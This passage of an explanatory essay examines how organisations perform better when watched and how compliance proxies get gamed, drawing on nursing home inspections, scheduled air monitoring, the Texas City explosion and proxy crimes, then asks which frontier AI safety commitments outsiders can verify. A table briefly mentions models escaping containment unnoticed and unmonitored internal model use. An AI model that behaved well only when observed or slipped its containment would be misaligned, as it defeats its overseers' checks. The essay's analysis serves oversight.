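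Lu also did not conclude that care got worse overall. If the published measures mattered most to residents' health, moving effort towards them could have been a good use of limited staff. Families could also learn something about the unpublished aspects by looking up citations, but they found these long-winded and hard to compare, so the study contrasts what families could see easily with what took them some work to find out.

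### Better behaviour while someone is watching

The government later gave the inspections much more weight. Lu (2023) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* that the five-star ratings introduced in 2008 rely heavily on deficiency citations. That gave nursing homes a reason to attend to everything an inspector might look at, and also to look good during the few days of the visit.

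*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) compared nursing homes' daily payroll records with inspection dates across the country. On the peak day of the response to an inspection, the average home used 10.2 more nurse hours and 6.6 more nursing assistant hours than usual. New admissions fell by 9 per cent. Homes also temporarily discharged more residents, mostly to hospitals, and took them back afterwards. The day after the inspection ended, staffing was back at its usual level or slightly below.

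Residents of highly rated homes do live longer, so the ratings have some value. To avoid simply comparing healthier people with sicker ones, Chen and Dillender used the fact that patients tend to choose a home nearby, so some end up in a better-rated home because of where they live. Staying in one reduced deaths within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. Nearly every home may make itself look better than it is, but the better homes still rate higher. The ratings can therefore help a family choose between two homes, but they may badly mislead a regulator deciding whether a home meets the minimum standard.

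Chen and Dillender also looked for crowding out after homes received citations. They found that some citations led to lasting improvement in the aspect of care they concerned, with little evidence of any effect, good or bad, on other aspects. This contrasts with Lu's result, and the reason may be that citations put less pressure on homes to move staff. A citation requires a home to fix one problem, whereas a published score can win or lose it customers every week.

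### One day in six

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied air pollution monitoring that followed a public schedule. Many American monitors collect particulates, the tiny particles in smoke and exhaust, on a filter that a technician has to fetch. To save money, the EPA let many sites run only one day in six, and it published the calendar for the whole year in advance. Counties that exceed the national limit face tighter controls on factories and can lose federal money for roads.

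Zou used daily satellite readings to compare haze on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, and found 1.6 per cent more haze on unmonitored days. Haze was similar across the five unmonitored days and fell sharply on the sixth, when the air was monitored. The gap was about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It exceeded 7 per cent when a county's particle readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when the air had been clean.

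Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to cheat, and found no gap around monitors that ran every day or around more than 800 monitors of toxic pollutants with no legal limit. When the government retired a monitor, pollution rose on the formerly monitored days, which closed the gap at that site.

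Pollution on unmonitored days did not noticeably change when a monitor closed. If factories had been saving their dirtiest work for those days, they should have become cleaner afterwards. So somebody was making a brief extra effort on monitored days, and the other five days were about as dirty as they would have been anyway. That extra effort did not crowd out effort on the other days, but those days were still neglected because nobody measured them, and people were breathing the air then too.

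The local government, rather than a firm, may have been responsible. Cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. The increase accounted for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, but Zou could observe it directly. Firms probably contributed too, since large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product makers, whose plants tend to run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can easily put off a shift. The satellite measures haze over an area 10 kilometres across, so it can't identify a particular chimney.

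A government follow-up, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), reached a similar conclusion for 2014 to 2020. It found that pollution was about 9 per cent higher on the off-days of monitors that ran one day in three, but its results for one day in six were inconclusive. Zou had found the opposite pattern, with a clear gap at one day in six and almost none at one day in three. The inspector general also found 4 per cent more pollution when daily monitors were off. Those monitors have no scheduled days off, so local agencies may have been timing maintenance for high-pollution days, or something like wildfire smoke may have both polluted the air and stopped the equipment.

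The inspector general did not accuse any specific site of cheating. The EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it never shared those analyses. Industry representatives had told the agency that it wouldn't be worthwhile for a factory to plan around the monitoring schedule. I would trust Zou's estimate more because it has better placebo tests.

 The EPA stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024 all the same.

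### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a tower that separates ingredients of petrol at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled it. The level gauge gave a false reading, a high-level alarm failed to sound, and flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The dead were contractors working in and around temporary office trailers nearby.

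Refineries have two different safety problems. Personal safety means preventing accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions. Process safety means keeping flammable, explosive or toxic material inside the pipes and tanks, which depends on gauges, alarms, valves and maintenance. A large site has enough personal injuries to calculate a rate each year and compare it with other sites, but it may go decades without a major explosion.

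According to *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019), an essay on the agency, investigators found that one organisational cause of the Texas City explosion was that BP's management "paid attention to, measured, and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety". Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Board, said that this focus on the injury rate had given a misleading picture of process safety, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007).

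A panel that BP commissioned, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of the company's American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) concluded that improving injury rates had given BP false confidence that its process safety was acceptable. The panel found weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, not only at Texas City.

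Managers can easily mistake a low injury rate for a low risk of explosion, because many learned that minor accidents warn of major ones, an idea that goes back to Herbert Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). The idea is plausible for falls, because the loose handrail that bruises one worker may kill the next, but the condition of a handrail does not show whether a level gauge works. Suppose a refinery halves its injuries from 40 to 20 a year by improving its ladders and handrails, while cuts to maintenance raise the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.15 to 0.75 a year. There is still a 95 per cent chance that the next year passes without an explosion, and the managers will then report that safety has improved.

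Distance made this worse because BP's directors in London were outsiders to the refinery, much as a regulator is. An injury rate was easier to report to them than the condition of a thousand instruments. Better information existed, but Merritt said that executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to process safety audits" (Claims Journal, 2007).

OSHA also relied on injury rates, sending inspectors mainly to workplaces where the rates were high. It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there between 1985 and 2005, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the Board considered OSHA's focus on high injury rates important but blamed it for reducing the agency's attention to rarer catastrophes. A refinery that lowered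 its injury rate could therefore expect fewer visits from inspectors who might have found the faulty gauge.

It is less certain that BP neglected the gauge *because* it was busy preventing falls. The Board also blamed cost-cutting and pressure to keep producing, and a company that wants to save money on maintenance will do so whether or not it runs a campaign about handrails. On that account, the injury rate contributed by reassuring everyone who might have objected. Investigators also wrote their 335-page report on Texas City because it exploded, and they did not study in the same way the refineries that watched their injury rates just as closely and never exploded.

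But other refiners had the same habit as BP. On the fifth anniversary of the explosion, Johnson reported in *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* that OSHA had stepped up its process safety inspections of refineries in 2007 and found many problems with how the refineries identified and repaired defective equipment. Trade associations were still citing low injury rates as evidence that refineries had become safer.

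### How compliance theatre arises

The Board's investigators also found a "check the box" mentality at Texas City, where staff signed off safety requirements that nobody had met. This is *compliance theatre*, visible compliance activity that does little to reduce the risk it is meant to address. A vague law, a court looking for evidence to rely on and a few sensible career decisions are enough to produce it, even when managers are honest.

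The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman argued that employers responded by creating things they could point to, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed attention to the law and left managers free to run the business much as before.

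Courts then increasingly accepted the presence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) found this pattern in 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges did this most when the person suing had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that the court could not observe.

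Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) extended the argument to corporate crime and other areas where American law treats firms more leniently if they have an internal compliance programme. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduced misconduct, and warned that the law might be encouraging expensive ones that are just for show while weakening deterrence. Lawyers and consultants who sell the programmes also have an interest in their spread.

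In an invented example, a working safety programme costs ten times as much as one that exists only on paper, but it also prevents accidents. On these figures, an honest accountant might still recommend the paper one.

| | Paper programme | Working programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Saving from accidents avoided | $0 | $700,000 |
| Expected reduction in penalties, if nobody can tell the two apart | $500,000 | $500,000 |
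| Net gain to the firm | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Net gain if investigators reject half of all paper programmes | $150,000 | $200,000 |

The working programme is profitable, but one that exists only on paper is more profitable until investigators can recognise at least 40 per cent of the fakes. If the law gave no credit for programmes, the fake would lose its advantage, but the real programme would lose the firm $300,000.

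Audits often fail to expose the fakes, and the accounting scholar Michael Power explained why in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors need something they can check, so they tend to examine an organisation's system of control rather than the underlying activity. In a chemical plant, an auditor would confirm that a procedure for testing valves exists and that someone has signed the forms. The auditor can do this from a conference room, and is sometimes paid by the plant.

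Power described two ways organisations respond to audits. They may hand the audit to a small group whose paperwork has little effect on anyone else, which wastes money but leaves the engineers alone. Or the audit's demands may spread into everyone's work, until people spend their time on whatever produces a record. In the second case, safety theatre could crowd out real safety work. An engineer who spends a month tracing an intermittent fault in a gauge may have nothing to show for it at the annual review, whereas closing 50 forms in that month would have left a record.

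### When formal programmes change conduct

Critics of this view point out that a programme adopted for appearances can still do some good. Edelman acknowledged that the people hired to run an equal opportunity office may take the job seriously and press for change. Paperwork can also lead to action, and most of the Massachusetts factories reported acting on plans they were free to ignore.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records, the ones a regulator would most like to reform,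 were less likely to keep it.

Facilities that volunteer may differ from others in ways that aren't in the data, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But the result fits the invented figures above, because frequent inspection makes it riskier to have a programme that exists only on paper. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

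The wording of the duty matters too. Chen and Dillender followed 14 kinds of nursing home citation whose effects they could measure. Some led to lasting improvements within about three months, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. Vagueness and small fines went together, so it is unclear which explains the difference. Still, the result roughly fits Edelman's account of ambiguous law.

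### Telling theatre from substance

An outsider who reads a safety manual can't tell whether anyone follows it. Someone with the right access could find out in several ways, most of which come from the studies of air pollution and nursing homes.

The most direct test is to measure the same thing when the firm does not expect it, with an instrument the firm doesn't control. Zou did this with a satellite, and the engineers who drove a Volkswagen to Seattle did it with equipment in the boot. If performance drops as soon as the official observer leaves, the firm was making the effort for the observer. A refinery could do the same by comparing signed records of valve tests with the control system's log of when each valve moved. If one in ten of the signed tests never took place, an auditor who checks 20 at random has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

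Outcomes that the firm does not report itself are also informative, as deaths were for the nursing home ratings. Explosions are too rare to be much help, so an auditor has to use earlier signs of trouble, such as leaks, alarms that fail when tested and repairs that are months overdue. A rise in recorded leaks may only mean that the plant has started looking for them properly, and a manager who is punished for the rise will soon stop looking.

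An investigator can also take last year's worst audit finding and ask who read it, what they spent on it and whether anyone delayed a start-up until the fault was fixed. BP had audits, but by Merritt's account they either never reached top management or produced no response when they did. If a safety programme has never made the firm lose a day's production, the firm may be unusually safe, but an investigator should inspect equipment such as valves before concluding that.

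None of these checks alone shows crowding out. Showing it requires records of the hidden work from before and after outside pressure on the visible work increases, preferably from some firms that faced the pressure and some that did not. Lu had earlier records because inspectors had been recording 190 items for every nursing home for years before anyone published a score. A regulator planning a new disclosure rule could create a similar baseline by testing a random sample of valves the year before the rule takes effect.

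## Can an easily proven rule stand in for a hard-to-prove one?

Enforcing rules against visible violations may also help against hidden ones, which is the best reason to doubt that the two kinds of enforcement compete. Prosecutors use easily proven charges to convict people whose worse crimes they cannot prove. In computer models, trivial rules can help a group keep its important rules working. Police forces have long argued that acting against minor disorder prevents serious crime.

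### Al Capone's taxes

By 1931 much of America knew that Al Capone, Chicago's leading gangster, ran illegal breweries, bribed officials and murdered rivals. These crimes were hard to prove in court, so federal prosecutors charged him with failing to pay income tax, and he went to prison for that. *Al Capone's Revenge* (Richman and Stuntz, 2005) discusses the case as the standard example of pretextual prosecution, in which the authorities suspect someone of one crime and charge them with a lesser, unrelated one.

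They think the usual defence of the practice is fairly strong. Prosecutors can't charge everyone who cheats on taxes or lies to investigators, so they need some way to choose. Choosing people who are already under investigation for something worse saves money. It also lowers the risk of injustice, because such a defendant is unlikely to be innocent of both crimes.

Legislatures sometimes go further and create an offence for this purpose. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) defines a proxy crime as conduct that is harmless in itself but that the law punishes to reduce some other harm. Tax evasion is not a proxy crime under this definition because it causes harm itself. A *proxy rule* is any easily proven rule that an authority uses to act against harmful conduct that is hard to prove, whether or not breaking the rule is harmful in itself.

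Bystranowski and Mungan classify proxy crimes by how the forbidden conduct relates to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. That relationship also affects how easily an offender can get around the rule.

| Relation to the harm | Example | What an offender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Comes before it | Possessing burglary tools | Burgle without the tools, or give up burglary |
| Comes after it | Taking more than $10,000 in cash across a border undeclared | Keep the cash at home and profit less, or give up the crime |
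| Is part of it | An official accepting a gift, as a proxy for bribery | Refuse the bribe, or risk the penalty |

To prove bribery, a prosecutor must show that the gift bought a favour, and such deals rarely leave a trace. A ban on accepting gifts removes the need to prove the deal, and an official can't take a bribe without breaking it. A ban on carrying burglary tools such as crowbars is easier to evade, because a burglar can break a window with a brick instead.

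Proxy crimes also catch innocent people. In *Benton v. United States* (1956), police found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars and other tools in the defendant's car. He was convicted under a law that covered any tool that "reasonably may be employed in the commission of any crime", unless the owner could explain having it. Judge Bazelon reversed the conviction because such tools have many legitimate uses.

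Bystranowski and Mungan express the trade-off in a model based on Becker's. A proxy crime is worth having if, at some level of punishment s,

**g[H(0) − (1 − p)H(s)] > (1 − g)B(s) + C(s, g)**

Here g is the share of people who would do the real harm if they stood to gain from it, H(s) is the average harm each of them would attempt when the penalty for the proxy is s, and p is the chance that enforcing the proxy stops a harm before it happens. The left side is the harm avoided through deterrence and early arrests. On the right, B(s) is the value of the innocent conduct that people give up, and C is the cost of enforcement and punishment. A law against carrying any useful tool would raise p, since the police could stop more burglars, but it would also raise B, since plumbers need tools. A law that banned only a short list of specialised lock picks would lower both p and B.

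One proposal for reducing the burden on innocent people is to let defendants prove that the harmful element was missing. An official could keep a gift by showing that the giver got nothing in return. A chemical plant with a missing maintenance log could use records from its control system to show that it had tested the valve. The standard of proof has to be low enough for honest defendants to meet but high enough that most others can't.

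The legal philosopher Michael Moore objects to punishing proxy conduct at all. He argues that if the conduct practically proves the worse crime, prosecutors can charge that crime, and if it doesn't, they are evading the burden of proof. This is a serious objection to imprisoning people for proxy conduct, but it has less force against a modest civil fine on a company, particularly where the regulator ordinarily has to show only that a breach is more likely than not.

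Richman and Stuntz have a different objection that also applies to companies. Other offenders learn from a conviction what the state punishes, and voters learn what their prosecutors have achieved. The lesson of Capone's conviction for gangsters was to stay out of the newspapers and at least appear to pay their taxes. Anthony Accardo, who took over much of Capone's organisation, never spent a night in jail and died in 1992 at the age of 86. Richman and Stuntz also describe how the US Justice Department charged terrorism suspects with immigration offences and then had trouble convincing the public that it had caught terrorists. They would still allow such charges where prosecutors have no realistic alternative.

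Suppose an inspector suspects that a plant has not tested its valve but can't prove it, and fines the plant for a missing notice instead. The plant puts up a notice and its competitors check their own notices, but the valve may still be untested. In the Madoff case, the SEC's staff similarly treated his late registration as the end of the matter instead of a reason to keep looking.

Capone's case also depended on prosecutors already knowing whom they wanted. A tax charge solved their problem of proof, but it would not have helped them find an unknown gangster, and random tax audits would have turned up mostly ordinary tax cheats. Likewise, a pretextual charge is no use against a plant that neglects its valves if nobody suspects that plant. The same limit applies when an authority uses consumer-deception law against an AI developer whose internal safety work it can't assess.

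### Trivial rules as practice

A trivial rule might still be useful because it shows people whether anyone enforces the rules. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules, such as speed limits, from "silly rules", such as dress codes, whose violation has no direct material effect on anyone else. In their example, men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep them warm in smoke, although this doesn't seem to improve the arrows. The village mocks the one man who makes his differently.

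The model simulates a group of 100 members. In each round the members meet in pairs, where one is the potential victim of an outsider and the other is a bystander. Some members always punish violations when they are the bystander, and the rest never do. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not, while a silly rule doesn't affect the victim's score. Punishers signal that they will punish, which slightly lowers their score in every encounter.

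Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, ignoring the signalling cost. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet, and they can leave permanently at any time. An encounter over a silly rule gives them no payoff but improves their estimate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three situations.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' initial belief | Effect of many cheap silly rules |
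|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, held firmly | No benefit, and the group shrinks if signalling is costly |
| False alarm | 60% | 60%, held weakly | The group is more likely to survive |
| Real decline | 40% | 60%, held weakly | The group breaks up sooner, which is better for its members |

A firm belief about how many bystanders punish violations carries the weight of 50 past encounters, and a weak one the weight of two. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the firm estimate from 60 to 59 per cent but the weak one from 60 to 40 per cent, so a few unlucky encounters can persuade people with weak beliefs to leave a good group. Silly rules give them more encounters from which to correct the mistake. With nine silly encounters for every important one, about three-quarters of the groups survived these mistaken doubts for the equivalent of 250 important encounters per member, keeping about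 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) asked whether trivial rules also help agents learn how to punish. Their software agents learned by trial and error to collect berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent started getting only 1 point per berry, and the delay made the cause very hard to work out. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

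Some groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. When an agent ate one, the others immediately saw it change colour, and any agent that hit a marked agent with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. Other groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, that worked the same way.

Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with two taboos ate less of it than groups with one, apparently because they had more practice at punishing. Some groups with only the useful taboo later went back to punishing innocent agents, while groups with two did not. But the second taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues suggest that enforcing a pointless rule may have lowered the score enough to cancel the benefit later in training.

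Both models leave out the features that make hidden failures hard to punish. Every breach is visible as soon as it happens, and the same individuals punish both kinds of breach. In the berry game, the poison acts slowly, but everyone can see who ate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also add silly encounters to the important ones instead of replacing them, so punishers never have to choose between enforcing a dress code and punishing a dangerous driver. Their model therefore leaves out the competition for time that causes crowding out.

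A firm that sees an agency fine its neighbours for missing notices learns that inspectors visit and are willing to issue fines, but not whether they can recognise an untested valve. A manager who hears of many fines for notices and none for valves may correctly conclude that only missing notices lead to fines.

The lesson may carry over better to people inside the firm. A technician deciding whether to report a missed test would want to know whether the agency acts on reports, and fines for visible breaches are some evidence that it does. This is plausible, but neither model includes an insider who can report a breach that others cannot see.

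### Broken windows and the New York slowdown

James Q. Wilson and George Kelling made a similar claim about cities in their 1982 essay *Broken Windows*, which the SEC later borrowed for a policy of the same name. The theory is that fighting small crimes creates a lawful environment, which helps deter serious ones (Los Angeles Times, *In New York, major crime complaints fell when cops took a break*, 2017). New York's police put the theory into practice in the 1990s.

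The results depend heavily on what police do about disorder. Oregon Knowledge Bank's *Policing Disorder* summarises a 2015 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, by Anthony Braga, Brandon Welsh and Cory Schnell. Where police tackled disorder, overall crime fell, including violent crime, property crime and drug offences. The most effective tactics focused on particular places and involved the community, while aggressive tactics against individuals were less effective.

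Braga, Schnell and Welsh updated their analysis nine years later in *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (2024). They again separated the strategies and found no significant reduction in crime from aggressive order maintenance. IACP's *Fixing the Right Broken Windows*, a summary for police chiefs, recommends community-driven problem-solving instead. So the evidence is better for fixing disorderly conditions than for arresting more people over them. It gives little support to an agency that wants to reduce serious violations by issuing more citations for minor ones.

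New York's police later came close to unintentionally testing the theory. In December 2014 a grand jury declined to indict the officer who had killed Eric Garner, an unarmed Black man, with a chokehold. Protests followed, and many officers thought the mayor sided with the protesters. On 20 December a gunman murdered two officers in their patrol car. The police then sharply reduced summonses and arrests for minor offences until mid-January.

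Broken windows theory predicts that serious crime will rise, at least eventually, when police cut back on enforcing minor laws. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, found that complaints of major crimes such as burglary and serious assault fell during such a slowdown and shortly afterwards. The fall was 3 to 6 per cent, according to a news report, *Study suggests proactive policing may do more harm than good* (2017). Sullivan and O'Keeffe concluded that aggressive enforcement of minor laws provokes more serious crimes. Sullivan told PsyPost, in *Aggressive policing tactics actually make crime worse, study suggests*, that they had ruled out a drop in reporting but had not identified what caused the decline.

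Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams (2021), in *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?*, reproduced the result but gave good reasons to doubt it. During the slowdown, summonses fell by about half and major crimes by about 7 per cent compared with the same weeks a year earlier, after allowing for the general trend. But when they ran the same comparison for 11 other pairs of years without a slowdown, six also showed a statistically significant change in major crime. In the winter of 2017-18, summonses fell by 29 per cent and major crime did not change.

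During the slowdown, summonses fell by about 80 per cent in some police precincts and by only 10 to 20 per cent in others. If the slowdown had reduced crime, crime should have fallen most where summonses fell most, but across 76 precincts there was almost no relationship between the two. Crimes inside buildings, where police don't patrol, fell more than crimes outdoors. Chalfin and colleagues conclude that the slowdown had little detectable effect on major crime in either direction.

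This weakens both the claim that enforcing laws against minor offences causes serious crime and the claim that such enforcement is urgently needed to prevent it. But seven weeks may be too short to judge the broken windows theory, since a neighbourhood's sense of order presumably takes longer to decay.

The slowdown also freed time that officers would otherwise have spent on minor offences, yet arrests for major crimes fell by 20 per cent, much more than major crimes did. If minor cases had been crowding out serious ones, one might expect those arrests to rise. But the officers were protesting and may have cut back on all their work, so the figures are weak evidence of what a willing police force would do with the extra time.

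### When a proxy works

Suppose a regulator can't watch a plant test its valves but can require a complete, signed log of the tests. The log is a useful proxy only if plants that neglect their valves are more likely to have gaps in it. Let h be the share of plants with untested valves, a the share of those plants with an incomplete log, and b the share of the other plants with one. Among plants with incomplete logs, the share with untested valves is

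**ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)**

If a equals b, this is h, and the regulator would do no better than choosing plants at random. The proxy becomes more useful as a rises relative to b. Both have to be measured, because a plausible link can turn out not to exist, as BP found after it took a falling injury rate as evidence that its Texas City refinery was unlikely to explode.

Forging the log also has to cost more than complying. A manager who has skipped the test can still run it, forge the log, or leave the log incomplete and risk a fine. Suppose the test costs $30,000, as before, and the expected fine for an incomplete log is $35,000. Forging the log takes $500 of staff time and carries a 10 per cent chance of a $100,000 penalty, for an expected cost of $10,500. A manager who cares only about money will forge it. The test becomes the cheapest choice only when the chance of exposing a forgery rises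 above 29.5 per cent.

The link must also hold once the rule is enforced. Careful managers may keep good logs because they are careful, but making a careless manager keep one doesn't make that manager careful. The proxy then loses its value even if nobody lies. Forgery speeds up this loss, as a hypothetical region of 1,000 plants illustrates. The regulator starts fining plants for incomplete logs, and managers, who vary in honesty, respond over three years.

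| | Before fines | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with untested valves | 200 | 160 | 150 |
| Of these, plants with incomplete logs | 160 | 40 | 5 |
| Plants with tested valves | 800 | 840 | 850 |
| Of these, plants with incomplete logs | 80 | 40 | 25 |
| All plants with incomplete logs | 240 | 80 | 30 |
| Share of incomplete logs that reveal untested valves | 67% | 50% | 17% |

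Before the fines, an inspector who visited a plant with an incomplete log had a two-in-three chance of finding an untested valve, compared with one in five at a plant chosen at random. By the third year, those chances were 17 and 15 per cent, so the log was almost useless for choosing where to inspect. Another 145 plants had untested valves but complete logs.

The rule has still done some good, since 50 more plants test their valves. But the number of incomplete logs has fallen by 88 per cent, and the number of plants with untested valves by only 25 per cent. A regulator that checked only the logs would think it had nearly solved the problem, and might cut the random inspections that could reveal the untested valves.

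The number of incomplete logs can fall because plants forge entries or because they start testing their valves. If all 160 negligent plants with incomplete logs had started testing, the gaps would also have disappeared, and the rule would have been a great success. To find out which happened, the regulator has to test the valves at a random sample of plants, including those with perfect logs.

A regulator could also choose a proxy that is harder to fake, such as the control system's automatic record of each valve's movements. Forging that record might take a skilled engineer and cost more than doing the test. Even a physical measurement can fail to detect a violation if the firm knows exactly when and how it will take place, as happened in the laboratory emissions tests of Volkswagen's cars.

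## Which frontier AI safety commitments can an outsider check?

A *frontier AI developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually publishes a *safety framework*, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. When it releases a model, it also publishes a *system card*, which reports its tests and safeguards. Anyone can read these documents, and an expert can check one against the other. But hardly anyone outside the company can watch the tests or inspect the safeguards, so outsiders are like a regulator that can read a chemical plant's signed log of valve tests but can't test the valves.

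### Where the commitments come from

The earliest commitments were voluntary, and breaking them carries no penalty. In 2023 the White House obtained eight pledges from leading AI companies, including pledges to test models before release, protect them from theft and label AI-made content. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

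A company may have several frameworks, each with its own commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which followed in May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The code defines this as something that "goes beyond best practice", as quoted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anyone can see whether a company has a framework, but specialists could argue for years about whether it goes beyond best practice. The public may not get the full text either. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework it keeps under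 the European code.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and turns some of these promises into legal duties. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets risk thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and deals with risks from its internal use of models. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

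With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must also report certain serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

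Each developer therefore writes most of the rule that binds it. This goes further than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which made factories write a plan but left them free to ignore it. But it gives developers a reason to promise little. If a company says only that it "may" use outside testers, instead of promising outside tests of every model, it can't break its word by skipping them. OpenAI says in its framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Such wording leaves an outsider with little to check, though there are decent reasons for it, since testing methods change every few months and a rigid promise could soon require an obsolete test.

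*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. In California, verification is the less developed part, and the report concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its means of evaluating AI systems.

The law may soon require more. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. That November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. Mandatory standards would give outsiders one set of criteria for judging every company, which they lack while each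 company writes its own.

### Published, followed and true

Asking whether a company has kept its commitment combines three questions: whether it published something, whether it followed what it published, and whether what it says about safety is true. OpenAI, for example, says it protects its unreleased model weights with encryption, detailed logging and a rule that several people must approve access. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI published this statement. Someone would have to look at the access logs to find out whether staff follow the approval rule, and someone with the right skills would have to try to steal the weights to find out whether they are safe from a capable thief.

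The table applies these questions to twelve common commitments, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to check. It uses the same four observers as before.

| Commitment | What is published | Who can tell whether the developer followed it | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The framework and its updates | Anyone | Whether staff use it |
| Include promised contents in system cards | The system card | An expert reading public documents | Whether the reported results are accurate and complete |
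| Label AI-made content | The labels, sometimes a tool to detect them | An affected third party, such as a user who tests some images | How much of the total output has no working label |
| Have outsiders test a model before release | Testers' names, sometimes their findings | An expert, in part | How much time and access the testers had |
| Apply risk thresholds | The thresholds and the rating given | An expert can see whether there is a rating | Whether the rating is right |
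| Report serious incidents | Whatever the company or the state releases | A person with inside access, or a victim | Incidents with no outside victim |
| Hold a model back at a threshold | The rule and the release date | A person with inside access | The judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable |
| Contain models during training and testing | A general description | A person with inside access, until a model gets out | Escapes that nobody noticed |
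| Protect model weights | A list of controls and security certificates | A person with inside access | Whether the controls would stop a capable thief |
| Monitor internal use of models | A general description | A person with inside access | How much activity goes unmonitored |
| Give resources to safety research | Pledges and research papers | A person with inside access | Budgets and computing time |
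| Protect whistleblowers | A policy, and the law | The employee concerned | Retaliation, and people who stayed silent |

Labelling is unusual because outsiders can largely answer all three questions. A researcher can generate 200 images, crop and compress them as an ordinary user might, and count how many still carry a detectable label. If labels fail on 2 per cent of images, the researcher should find about four failures. As with the mystery shoppers' purchases on Temu, the company sells the thing that needs testing. The method works less well for output that the public can't generate, such as images from a customer's modified version of the model.

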